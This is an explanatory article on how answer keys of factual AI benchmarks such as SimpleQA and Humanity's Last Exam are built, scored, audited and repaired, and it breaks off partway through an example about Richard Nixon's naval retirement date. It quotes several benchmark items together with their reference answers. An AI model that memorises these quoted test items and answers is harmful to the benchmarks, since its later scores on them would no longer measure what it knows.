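# Verifying the answer keys of factual question benchmarks

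## What an answer key is and how it produces a score

A factual benchmark is a set of questions with short, checkable answers that researchers use to measure how often an AI model gets facts right. Each question has a reference answer, which is the answer that counts as correct. A question and its reference answer make up one item, and all the reference answers in a benchmark form its answer key. Companies publish the resulting scores when they release new models, and researchers use them to compare models, both assuming that the key is right.

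SimpleQA, which the AI company OpenAI released in October 2024, is a widely used example. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe how they built its 4,326 items in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. One item asks "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and its reference answer is Michio Sugeno. The item also links to web pages that support the answer, including the awards booklet of IEEE (2010), a professional association of engineers, which honours Sugeno for work on the theory of fuzzy sets.

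The model is given only the question. Suppose it responds that Michio Sugeno won the award. A separate program called the grader, now usually a language model itself, reads the question, the reference answer and the response, and marks the response correct. This raises the share of the 4,326 questions marked correct by about 0.023 percentage points. The grader only compares the response with the reference answer and does not look up who won the award. If the key held the wrong name, a model would lose the point for giving the right name and gain it for giving the same wrong one.

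### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

OpenAI hired people it calls AI trainers to browse the web and write questions under fixed rules. The most important rule was that each question must have a single, indisputable answer, so trainers had to specify its scope. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" could be answered with either Chicago or the law firm Sidley & Austin, so a trainer had to ask which city or which company. Trainers also had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when".

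The answer also had to stay the same over time. A question about Meredith's partner in the television series Grey's Anatomy goes out of date as new seasons appear, unless it specifies a season, such as season 13. Trainers could not add "as of 2023" to a question, because Wei and colleagues thought this would make it contrived. But every question had to be answerable as of 31 December 2023, and trainers had to link to a page that supported the reference answer.

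To keep the questions hard, the writer also checked responses from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could use a question only if at least one response was wrong. This is a mild form of adversarial selection, which means keeping only the items that chosen models answered incorrectly. When a writer had the fact wrong, a model that gave the true answer appeared to be wrong, so the question passed. This kind of filter probably lets false reference answers through more easily than true ones.

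OpenAI then used ChatGPT to flag questions that lacked units, had more than one answer or had an answer that might change, and sent those back to the trainers for revision. Next, a second trainer answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and judged whether the question had a single answer that would not change. OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers disagreed or if the second trainer said no on either point. Together, the two trainers found two to four web pages per question, and OpenAI required these to come from at least two different websites.

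Checking that two people agree is a good way to catch one person's mistake, such as a misread date. It works less well when both read the same error in the same place, and Wikipedia is a source for roughly 3,500 of the 4,326 items. The two-website rule helps, though one site may have copied from the other. OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the finished items were faulty.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, Google, 2025) reduced the set to 1,000 items because the original contained incorrect reference answers and many highly similar questions, and leaned too heavily towards certain topics and types of answer.

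### From grades to a score

The grader gives each response one of three grades. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) illustrates them with a question about which Dutch footballer scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

| Grade | When it applies | Example response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The response contains the whole reference answer and does not contradict it | "Wout Weghorst" |
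| Incorrect | The response contradicts the reference answer, even tentatively | "Virgil van Dijk" |
| Not attempted | The response neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

The "not attempted" grade exists because a model that admits ignorance does less harm than one that makes up a name. With this third grade, a single percentage can no longer describe the result, so Wei and colleagues compute two. Let *c* be the number of correct responses, *i* the number of incorrect ones and *n* the number not attempted.

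- Overall correct = *c* / (*c* + *i* + *n*)
- Correct given attempted = *c* / (*c* + *i*)

They then combine the two numbers into an F1-score, which is their harmonic mean, or twice their product divided by their sum. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number, so a model has to do well on both to get a high score. If a model is right on 80% of the questions it attempts but attempts so few that it gets only 19% of all questions right, its F1-score is about 30%, while an ordinary average would give it almost 50%.

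For example, OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview answered 42.7% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 48.1% incorrectly, and did not attempt the other 9.2%. Its overall correct score is therefore 42.7%. It attempted 42.7 + 48.1 = 90.8% of the questions, so its correct given attempted score is 42.7 / 90.8, or 47.0%. Its F1-score is 2 × 42.7 × 47.0 / (42.7 + 47.0), or 44.8%.

Substituting the two definitions into the harmonic mean gives a shorter formula, which Wei and colleagues set out in an appendix:

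F1 = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)

An incorrect response counts twice in the denominator and a response not attempted counts once, so the F1-score penalises wrong answers more than unattempted ones, but only lightly. Wei and colleagues point out that a model always raises its expected F1-score by giving an answer it is more than 50% sure of. By the same algebra, the exact break-even point is lower, at about half the model's current F1-score. With an F1-score of 44.8%, o1-preview would gain on average from any guess with a better than 23% chance of being right. The paper also proposes a stricter score, which awards one point for a correct response, nothing for one not attempted and minus *p* points for an incorrect one. With *p* set to 9, a model scores above zero only if it is right on more than 90% of the questions it attempts, and none of the models in the paper did that.

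The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. On the test of stored knowledge in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of factual tests from Google, OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of all questions correctly and its GPT-5 answered 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the time, against 1.9% for o3, and was right more often when it did answer, so its F1-score was higher, at 59.7 against 57.6.

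The research group Epoch AI reports the plain share of correct answers on its benchmark page, *SimpleQA Verified*, because it considers this easier for readers to interpret. To keep models from declining questions, it has also instructed them since August 2026 to treat the test as a guessing game with no penalty for errors. Without this instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. Across the models that Epoch AI retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. The new scores are better evidence of how much each model knows, but they no longer show whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge.

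### Tests with and without search

All the SimpleQA scores above come from closed-book tests, in which the model must answer from memory, without search or documents. The term comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), which trained a language model to answer questions given only the question. Its correct answers had to come from its parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

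When a model has a search tool, the same questions instead test whether it can find a page and read it properly. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect results on SimpleQA Verified when models may use tools, so they recommend the benchmark only for closed-book testing. The FACTS Leaderboard has a separate set of questions for search and gives every model the same search engine. GPT-4.1 beat Claude 4.5 Opus on the closed-book questions, 51.5% to 30.6%, but lost to it on the search questions, 64.6% to 73.2%. Scores from one kind of test are therefore a poor guide to how models would rank on the other.

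The difference also affects how easy it is to notice errors in the key. A closed-book model misses many questions because it lacks the knowledge to answer them, and a faulty item is easy to overlook among those misses. As fewer misses come from missing knowledge, errors in the key account for a larger share.

### How a key goes wrong

Items can have several kinds of faults, and the repair for one is often useless for another. The Orrin Bridge in the town of Tarnholt, both invented, can illustrate all of these faults.

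A wrong key is a reference answer that is false for the question as written. For example, an item might ask what year a bridge opened, and the trainer might type 1913 when every record gives 1931. The question itself is fine, so the benchmark's makers only need to look up the fact and change the stored answer.

Suppose an item asks how long a bridge is, and the reference answer is 210 metres. That is the length of the main span, but the whole bridge with its approaches measures 640 metres. The question is ambiguous, meaning that it has more than one correct answer or more than one reasonable reading. Changing the reference answer to 640 would penalize models that answer 210 instead of those that answer 640. The makers have to rewrite the question to specify the main span or the whole bridge.

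A disputed fact looks similar, but clearer wording doesn't resolve it. For example, a question may ask who designed a bridge when the town archive credits one engineer and the national register credits another. The question is already clear, and more checking may only confirm that reliable sources disagree. The makers can accept both names or drop the item.

An acceptable variant is an answer that means the same as the reference answer but differs in wording or format. If the key lacks one, the grader can mark a correct answer wrong even though the question and the reference answer are both sound. For example, the key gives the Tarnholt Bridge and Iron Company as the builder of a bridge, the model answers with the company's usual abbreviation, TBIC, and the grader marks it incorrect. The benchmark's makers can list the variant next to the reference answer or give the grader better instructions.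 For numbers, they can store a tolerance range, the span of values that count as correct.

Near-duplicate items are each sound when read alone. One item asks what year the Orrin Bridge opened, and another asks what year traffic first crossed the bridge at Tarnholt. A model that can answer one can almost certainly answer the other, so the benchmark counts the same knowledge twice. Fact-checking each item will not reveal this; somebody has to compare the items with each other and delete one.

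Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, distinguish between ambiguous wording, incorrect keys and improper grading, and note that grading problems take more work to detect. A reviewer can find a wrong key by reading the item and checking the fact, but must also read the models' responses to find that the grader rejected a correct one.

One item often needs several repairs. In an audit (a check of items after they have been written) of *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a benchmark on the Islamic scholarly tradition, experts reviewed 462 suspect questions and corrected 112 of them. They reworded 82 questions, revised 78 reference answers, adjusted the scoring rules or the accepted answers for 58 questions, and changed the keyed option in 12 multiple-choice questions. With three corrections to source passages, the total was 233 repairs, or about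 two for each corrected question. An audit that looked only for false answers would have missed many of these problems.

Correcting a key also makes new scores harder to compare with earlier ones. For *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), which compares services that run AI models for customers, Artificial Analysis corrected the keys to only two questions in one test and updated the grader. It warns that raw scores on the new version of that test are not directly comparable with the old ones.

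## Checking reference answers by hand

The grader never looks up the facts, so it cannot detect a wrong reference answer. Someone has to go back to the question and find the correct answer.

People check reference answers by hand in two ways. In a blind re-answer, the checker sees only the question and finds an answer, which someone then compares with the key. In a review, the checker sees the question, its reference answer and often the writer's explanation, and judges whether the reference answer is right.

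Reviewing an existing answer is usually quicker than answering from scratch, and a reviewer can sometimes judge an item that they could not have solved alone. But a reviewer who already has an answer may look for pages that support it. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, includes an item about how long a single-dose ampule of medicine stays usable after someone punctures it in a sterile environment. The keyed answer is one hour. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the American pharmacy standard and concluded that the one-hour limit covers vials but not ampules, which staff should use immediately. It also found slides from a pharmacy regulator's meeting that could easily mislead a reader. A reviewer who searched for ampules and one hour might well find those slides and approve the item. Someone answering from scratch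 could make the same mistake, but would not start with the one-hour answer in mind.

In blind re-answering, the checker can also make mistakes, so a mismatch does not prove that the reference answer is wrong. Someone still has to work out whether the error is in the reference answer, the question, the checker's work or the program that compared the two answers.

### SimpleQA's third trainer

OpenAI twice had trainers answer SimpleQA questions without seeing the existing answers. First, a second trainer answered every question. Then, after the benchmark was finished, Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The grader marked 944 of these answers correct and 56 incorrect. The researchers read all 56 and sorted them by cause.

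| Cause of the mismatch | Items |
|---|---|
| The grader rejected an answer that did match the key | 15 |
| The third trainer answered only part of the question, such as the year when it asked for month and year | 7 |
| The third trainer contradicted the page they cited, for example by misreading it | 6 |
| The item itself was faulty | 28 |

Only half of the mismatches came from faults in the benchmark, so the third trainer's score of 94.4% understates how good the key is.

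Twenty-eight faulty items in a random sample of 1,000 is 2.8%, which Wei and colleagues round to about 3%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1.9% to 4.0%, using Wilson's method, which suits small percentages. Across all 4,326 items, that means between 84 and 174 faulty ones, with 121 as the best estimate.

The most common faults were ambiguous questions and conflicting sources rather than plainly false answers. Some questions asked for the distance between two cities without specifying whether by road or by air. Another asked when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve, for which history.com and Wikipedia give different dates. A third asked about the showing of John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce at the Pacific National Exhibition, where it appeared in both 2014 and 2015. This is roughly what one would expect, since the second trainer's check removes most mistakes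 made by one trainer, but an ambiguous question can survive if both trainers read it the same way.

The 2.8% is probably best treated as a minimum, because the researchers read only the 56 mismatches. They point out that their estimate assumes the grader never accepted a wrong answer. The error from this assumption is likely to be small. When they read 300 graded model responses, they disagreed with the grader on two, and if it had wrongly passed one in 200 of the third trainer's answers, they would have missed at most five more faulty items. The larger problem is that an item counted as sound whenever the third trainer's answer matched the key, even if that answer was false.

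### Does agreement make an answer true?

The argument for SimpleQA's answer key is that its answers are true because two people reached each one independently. This inference depends on several premises.

OpenAI's rule of keeping only questions on which two trainers agree relies partly on two people rarely making the same mistake. Suppose that each trainer independently gets one question in ten wrong, and that two wrong answers match one time in five. Out of 1,000 questions, both trainers would be right on 810 and both wrong on 10, and they would give the same wrong answer on 2 of those 10. The rule would then keep 812 questions, 2 of them with false answers. The key's error rate would be about 0.25%, compared with 10% for each trainer.

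That calculation also assumes that the trainers' mistakes are unrelated, which is false if both read the same page. Suppose both trainers rely on the same wrong page for each of 20 of the 1,000 questions. All 20 questions survive, and with about 2 coincidences among the rest, 22 of about 816 surviving questions have false answers. That is 2.7%, roughly ten times as many as before. A third trainer who finds the same page will also agree, so a check like OpenAI's would catch none of the 20.

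SimpleQA's trainers relied heavily on Wikipedia. The next most common source, with 410 items, is fandom.com, which hosts fan-written wikis. OpenAI's two-website rule applied to both trainers' pages combined, so the second trainer could satisfy it by citing the page the question writer had found and one other.

The argument also holds only if the question has one reasonable reading. Two trainers who both assume that a distance is by road will agree on a figure, and a model that gives the distance by air will be marked wrong. Their agreement is some evidence of how most people would read the question, but it does not make the model's answer false.

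The trainers also had more errors to catch than usual, since the difficulty filter probably let false answers through more easily than true ones.

When two checkers agree on an answer, it is unlikely that one of them made a slip, but both may have trusted a source that is wrong. Adding more checkers does little to catch that error if they all search in the same way. At least one checker has to start from a different source, such as the records of the body that gave an award instead of an encyclopedia's summary of them.

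### Three audits of Humanity's Last Exam

OpenAI's check of SimpleQA used one team and one definition of a fault. Results can change greatly when the team or the definition changes. Humanity's Last Exam is the best documented case because three groups have audited its answer key.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected the 2,500 questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics, with a prize pool of $500,000. A question with an exact answer qualified only if every model the organisers tried got it wrong. People with graduate degrees then scored the questions, but the organisers did not expect them to verify an explanation in full if that would take more than five minutes, and estimated three to five minutes for a whole review (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). For many questions, the writer may have been the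 only person to work through the answer before release. After release, the organisers invited the public to report errors.

In an audit published in July 2025, FutureHouse used an AI agent called Crow and independent experts to compare the answers to the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with the published literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse's own figure for contradicted answers was 29 ± 3.7%. That margin does not reflect how errors are defined, and the figure rises to about half if the answers that depend on interpretation also count as errors.

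FutureHouse objected to one key that gives oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. Scientists have made only five atoms of oganesson. Chemists expect it to be a solid, and some doubt that it is "noble". FutureHouse also pointed to papers, including one from 2002, that list the noble gases in terrestrial matter and leave oganesson out. The key is defensible under one very literal reading, but a well-informed chemist would probably give a different answer.

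The benchmark's developers replied in a revised version of their paper in September 2025. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium gave much the same reply in the version that *Nature* published in 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. They had recruited students from leading American universities to fully solve samples of questions from the whole benchmark. The student, the question's writer and the organisers discussed each error the student flagged until they agreed. After two rounds, with repairs in between, the developers estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers. The 2025 version reports 300 questions per round and the *Nature* version 200, but this makes little difference to the 95% interval, which is about 12% to 20% with 300 questions and 11% to 21% with 200.

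They also reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions, following FutureHouse's proposal, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. If one dissenting expert had been enough to count a question as faulty, the rate would have been 25%. So the decision rule accounts for 7 of the 11 percentage points between their figure and FutureHouse's.

The authors give three reasons for the stricter rule. Sometimes only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. Some questions draw on the question writer's own experiments, which outsiders cannot easily look up. And some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, but outside reviewers looked for proof that the option was true.

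FutureHouse also criticised an item that asks which of several foods adult snakeflies are on record as eating. The key is nectar. FutureHouse found records of nectar feeding for related insects but none for snakeflies, though it allowed that such papers might exist. The question's writer had already stated in the item's explanation that several papers do record it, and that the other options involve species from New Zealand, where no snakeflies live. A reader choosing among the options will therefore pick nectar, but may not find evidence that snakeflies eat it.

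Letting a question's writer reply can help, because the writer often knows the subject better than anyone else involved. But accepted questions earned their writers co-authorship of the paper, and the best ones earned prizes of $500 or $5,000, so writers had reasons to defend them. The true error rate for chemistry and biology is probably between 18% and 29%, and even 18% is six times SimpleQA's 3%. This must be partly because a second person can look up a SimpleQA answer in a few minutes, while many of these questions need a specialist.

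The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. The team, from the Chinese company Alibaba, worked in two stages. In the first, outside experts judged the question, the answer and the explanation separately, and several AI models attempted each question eight times. The company's own experts then weighed the evidence and passed an item unchanged only if they had positive grounds for thinking that both the question and the answer were sound. In the second stage, two teams of experts separately proposed repairs, models added further proposals, and the company's experts chose or combined them into a final version.

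The result was 668 sound items, 1,143 repaired items and 689 undecided ones. For one mathematics item, the experts needed no source to show that the key was wrong, because they worked out the first few cases and its formula did not fit them. In a medical item about paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements, they changed the site of the damage from the reticular formation to the midbrain.

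The 27% figure understates how much of the benchmark was sound, because many repairs changed only the written explanation, which is not used in grading. The team also attempted repairs mainly in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Doubtful items in engineering, the humanities and other subjects, which together make up about 22% of the benchmark, mostly stayed undecided because experts could not settle them as reliably.

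The effect on scores is more informative. Zhai and colleagues ran eight models from late 2025 and early 2026 on the original and repaired versions of the text-only questions, with five attempts at each question. The following table shows the percentage of correct answers for the seven models for which they give full figures. The two right-hand columns cover only items whose question or reference answer changed.

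| Model | All items, original | All items, repaired | Change (points) | Changed items, original | Changed items, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.42 | 48.20 | +7.78 | 18.99 | 48.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.95 | 46.80 | +7.85 | 20.03 | 50.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.35 | 43.30 | +9.95 | 14.44 | 52.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.00 | 38.80 | +8.80 | 14.20 | 48.16 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.00 | 38.20 | +8.20 | 14.20 | 48.48 |
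| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.90 | 36.40 | +11.50 | 7.87 | 47.45 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.94 | 29.00 | +9.06 | 8.25 | 43.07 |

Every model gained about 8 to 12 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the changed items. The gains given in the paper's text differ from those in its table by up to about one point. The order of the models stayed the same, except that the repair separated two that had tied.

The table also gives a rough count of the faults that affect scores. If the unchanged items score the same in both versions, the overall gain equals the gain on the changed items multiplied by their share of the benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro's overall gain is 7.78 and its gain on the changed items is 29.94, so the share is 26%. The estimate is 26% for five of the seven models, and 24% and 29% for the other two. This suggests that the team thought it necessary to change the question or answer in about a quarter of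 the text-only items, which is far closer to the other audits' results than 73% is. The undecided items could raise this share.

| Who audited | Questions | What counted as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse: an AI agent and outside experts | 321 in chemistry and biology | Published papers contradict the answer | 29% |
| The benchmark's authors: several experts, with a reply from the writer | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement remains after discussion | 18% |
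| The same review with a looser rule | Biology, chemistry and health | One expert dissents | 25% |
| The benchmark's authors: students, writers and organisers | Sample from all subjects | Disagreement remains after discussion | 15.4% |
| Zhai and colleagues: outside and company experts, with AI models | Text-only, all subjects | The question or answer needed a change | About 26% |

### Choosing items from models' responses

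Few benchmark makers can afford to have experts review thousands of items. Truong and colleagues use models' existing responses to pick the items most worth an expert's attention. One of their signals is the item-total correlation, a standard tool in educational testing. It measures whether the models that get an item right also do well on the whole benchmark.

The following invented example has six models and two items. A 1 means the grader marked the response correct, and a 0 means it did not.

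| Model | Total score (out of 100) | Item X | Item Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 70 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| **Correlation with total** | | **+0.68** | **−0.62** |

The models that got item X right scored 66.7 on average, and those that got it wrong scored 43.3. For item Y, the two models that got it right scored lower, averaging 40 compared with 62.5 for the other four. The correlation expresses this relationship between item and total score on a scale from −1 to +1. It is the covariance of the item's column and the total score, divided by the product of their standard deviations.

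Item Y is worth checking because its key might repeat a common mistake. Weaker models would then earn the point by making the same mistake, while stronger models would lose it by answering correctly. The item could also be sound, since with only six models, weaker ones can easily outscore stronger ones on a single item by chance.

Truong and colleagues explain why the correlation ought to be positive. They start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that average really captures everything about a model's ability, then the chance that model *i* gets item *j* right must follow the Rasch model:

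P(correct) = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the item's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A more able model then has a better chance on every item, so no two items can have a negative covariance. The covariance of an item with the total score is the item's own variance plus its covariances with all the other items:

Cov(Xⱼ, S) = Var(Xⱼ) + Σₖ≠ⱼ Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ)

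This sum is positive if the item has any variance. A negative correlation therefore means that the item or the grader is faulty, the sample of models is too small, or the assumption fails. The assumption can fail for sound items when a benchmark mixes very different skills.

For their main test, the researchers used a related measure, the tetrachoric correlation, which compares items in pairs. They took responses from 40 to 91 models on each of nine benchmarks, flagged the 50 most suspicious items in each, and gave them to reviewers who included two licensed medical professionals and a native Thai speaker. The highest rate of real faults in any benchmark was 84%, or 42 of the 50 flagged items.

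Only some of those faults were wrong keys. In one clinical question, the keyed answer was that blood lactate falls during intense exercise. In a Thai exam, scanning had turned the numeral seven into a similar-looking three, which removed the right answer from the options. The reviewers also counted ambiguous questions and grading errors, and grading errors can outnumber the other faults. In the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers found about 30 faulty items. By their percentages, 28 of these were grading errors, one was an ambiguous question and one was a wrong key. One grader accepted $7 but not $7.00.

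The method's precision rose as the researchers added models and drew them from more organisations. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Even then, each of their measures missed some faulty items that the others caught.

The correlation is also undefined when no model's response matches the key, because the item's column then contains only zeros and its standard deviation is zero. This limit matters a good deal for a benchmark like SimpleQA. A wrong key will often lead to a column of zeros, because models that know the truth are marked wrong and models that guess seldom give the same false answer. In the table of results, such an item looks the same as a very hard question.

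A checker who wants to separate the two has to look at the models' answers as well as the grader's marks. If many models independently give the same answer and the key has a different one, an expert should look at the item. Zhai and colleagues used a similar check, in which consistent failure by several strong models could send an item back to their experts. They also found that models' stated confidence rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points on average after the team fixed faulty question wording, so unusually low confidence may help identify unclear questions. None of these signals helps when the models make the same mistake as the key.

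### Why flagged items give no error rate

Auditing only suspicious items is a good way to find faults, but it doesn't show how common they are across the benchmark. Suppose a statistical method flags 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, and reviewers find that 42 of the 50 are faulty. The 84% error rate among flagged items can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because those items were selected for looking suspicious. The overall error rate is at least 4.2%, and could be higher because nobody has checked the other 950 items.

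The same caution applies to the audit of IslamicTurathBench. Experts corrected 112 of 462 suspect questions (24%), but this is not an error rate for the rest of the benchmark. Earlier checks can also miss errors. A previous team had labelled 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as faulty, and the expert who reviewed the flagged items for Truong and colleagues found 16 more.

Reviewers can estimate how many unflagged items are faulty by checking a random sample of them. If they check 100 of the 950 unflagged items and find 3 faulty, the best estimate for the whole group is 3% of 950, or about 28 items. Adding the 42 known faults gives roughly 70, or 7% of the benchmark. However, finding 3 faults in 100 is compatible with a fault rate anywhere from about 1% to 8.5%, which puts the total between about 52 and 122 faulty items. A larger sample would narrow the range.

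SimpleQA's third-trainer check has a mild version of the same weakness. Its 1,000 items were a random sample, so it can support an estimate of the error rate, but the researchers examined only the answers that didn't match. Checking 100 of the 944 matching answers against different sources would have given some idea of how many errors all three trainers shared.

### When models help to repair the key

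Once reviewers have found a faulty item, someone has to write a new answer, and a strong model can propose one. Zhai and colleagues gave a model the question, the old answer and explanation, and earlier model responses, then asked it for the correct answer, or a blank if it was unsure. Human experts made the final choice. But experts who see a model's proposal are checking an answer instead of finding one, so they may lean towards it, as reviewers do towards the original key.

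Suppose experts can settle 80 of 100 faulty items from the evidence, and for the other 20 they adopt the answer most models gave. If that answer is right for 12 of the 20, the other 8 new keys are wrong, and every model that gave the same wrong answer earns a point for it. Later audits will have trouble finding these errors because most models' answers match the key.

The scores in HLE-Verified fit this worry, but they also fit a more innocent explanation. After repair, all seven models scored higher on the changed items than on the whole benchmark. Grok 4.1 scored 43.07% on the changed items and 29.00% overall, and GPT-5.2 scored 52.48% and 43.30%. Repairs that favoured the models' answers would produce this pattern. But the benchmark's makers accepted only questions that models were marked wrong on, so a question with a wrong key could be accepted even if the models answered it correctly.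 With the key corrected, such questions would be easier for models than those they had actually got wrong.

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking does not appear to have benefited more than its rivals. It gained 34.28 points on the changed items, the fourth-largest gain of the seven models. A bias that favored all the models would be harder to detect, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes and their scores would rise together.

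A direct test would be to have experts answer a random sample of the repaired questions from scratch, without seeing the old key or any model's proposal. If their answers match the new key about as often for repairs proposed by models as for those proposed by people, the bias from using models to propose repairs is probably small.

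## Confirming answers with a web search

Many benchmark makers also check the answer key with a search engine, or with a model that can run searches. The checker searches for the question, reads the results and compares them with the reference answer. A match can support three different claims, some much better than others.

An item might ask what year the Orrin Bridge opened, with 1931 as the reference answer. A checker who finds one page with that year knows that the answer is online, and one who finds that all the relevant pages give 1931 knows that the sources agree. Neither finding proves that the bridge opened in 1931, because every page may have copied the year from the same mistaken guidebook.

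The answers in a good key can be found in published sources, are agreed on by those sources, and are true. It is unfair to expect a model to know a fact that no one has published. If sources disagree, a model can lose the point for repeating a reliable page, and if the answer is false, the benchmark rewards errors. A web search almost completely settles whether an answer can be found. It tests agreement only among the pages it returns, and it is evidence of truth only to the extent that those pages got the fact independently.

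### How four benchmarks run the check

He, Li and colleagues (2024) at Alibaba built *Chinese SimpleQA*, a Chinese-language counterpart of SimpleQA. They collected documents from sources such as Wikipedia and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write questions and answers from them. GPT-4o then checked each pair against pages from Google and Bing. It was told to pass a pair only if the pages confirmed the answer and contained no conflicting one.

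Two people then independently searched for each answer, and each supplied at least two links to authoritative sources such as Wikipedia or Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia. If their answers differed, a third person looked at both and decided. The team kept an item only if the human answer matched the model's.

Of 10,000 generated pairs, about 6,310 were hard enough to keep. Automated checks removed another 2,840, leaving about 3,470, and human review cut those to about 3,000. Reviewers therefore rejected roughly one in seven of the items that had passed the model's search check, though some of those rejections were probably for poor wording rather than false answers.

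One weakness of this design is that every stage may rely on the same article. GPT-4o can write a question from a Wikipedia page, find that page again in the search results and approve the answer, and the annotators may then consult it too. If an annotator finds a better source that gives a different answer, the final comparison removes the item instead of correcting it, because the human answer no longer matches the model's.

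FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part of Google's FACTS Leaderboard, also starts with a model's answer. Cheng and colleagues gave real users' questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro with search, and kept those where a Wikipedia page in the results supported its answer. They then filtered the questions for difficulty, and three annotators independently judged each remaining question and answer. The annotators saw the proposed answer and a link, but were told to consult the wider web. They marked an answer as inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it, if they found no support for it, or if they found evidence both for and against it. Annotators could propose a simple correction, which a new annotator then accepted or rejected.

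Every item also needed a Wikipedia page that confirmed the answer. Cheng and colleagues chose Wikipedia because it is probably in the training data of every large language model, so a wrong answer suggests that the model failed to recall something it had been exposed to. The rule therefore mainly serves to select facts that models had a chance to learn. It also excludes true answers that Wikipedia contradicts.

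For FACTS Search, the part of the leaderboard that tests models with a search tool, people wrote 328 of the 1,884 questions. Automated methods produced the rest from Wikipedia and from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. Three raters then checked every item in three ways:

- They used Google to check that the answer was correct.
- They looked for different answers that could also be correct.
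- They judged whether the answer was likely to change within five years.

The team kept an item only if all three raters approved it on every point. Searching for rival answers is the most useful addition, though it works best if the rater leaves the proposed answer out of the query.

SimpleQA Verified started from SimpleQA's existing answer key. Haas and colleagues ran several search-equipped models on the questions, compared the models' answers with the pages linked in SimpleQA, and reviewed the conflicts, a step they call source reconciliation. For non-numeric answers, they dropped questions that were clearly ambiguous or had more than one answer in the sources, and corrected answers and links where they could. This cut the set from 1,218 items to 1,117. For numeric answers, an automated check required every source to be within 5% of the reference answer, which removed another 44 items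 and left 1,073.

| Benchmark | Who proposes the answer | Who checks it | If sources conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese SimpleQA | GPT-4o, from a document | GPT-4o with search results, then people who search for themselves | The item fails |
| FACTS Parametric | Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | Three people who see the answer | The annotators correct or drop the item |
| FACTS Search | Human writers or automated methods | Three people who see the answer | The team drops the item unless all three approve it |
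| SimpleQA Verified | SimpleQA's trainers | Search-equipped models, the linked pages and the paper's authors | The authors correct or drop the item; numbers may differ by up to 5% |

The two reconciliation steps removed 145 of 1,218 items, or 12%, about four times the 3% error rate that OpenAI estimated for SimpleQA. However, Haas and colleagues counted conflicts between sources rather than errors, and some of the answers they removed may have been true. When they thinned out the set, they had also favoured questions that three leading models got wrong, and such questions tend to have more wrong keys. Still, several models that search separately will probably find more conflicting pages than one trainer who stops at the first good answer.

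Numeric answers seem to have been the bigger problem. Haas and colleagues later sorted 201 numeric items by how precise an answer should be. If those were the numeric items that survived reconciliation, the 5% rule removed 44 of 245 (18%), while 101 of the 973 other items (10%) were removed.

The 5% rule is also looser than the grading. One item asks how many UN Volunteers served around the world in 2019. The key is 8,282, and the grader accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365, but reconciliation would have allowed sources to differ from the key by about 414. If a reliable page gave 8,600, the item would pass the check, but a model that had learned 8,600 would be marked wrong. The same can happen with small counts, for which the grader requires an exact match. A source that gives 26 when the key is 25 is only 4% off. Using the same range for both steps would fix this.

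### When Nixon left the Naval Reserve

Wei and colleagues found a disagreement in SimpleQA over when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. It is a good test of these protocols because the question is clear and has one true answer, but websites give different dates.

The navy's biography, the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Richard Milhous Nixon*, includes a transcript of his service that dates his retirement to 1 June 1966. The Nixon Library's *President Nixon* gives the same date. Other websites, including Pacific Wrecks, which has military biographies, give 6 June 1966.

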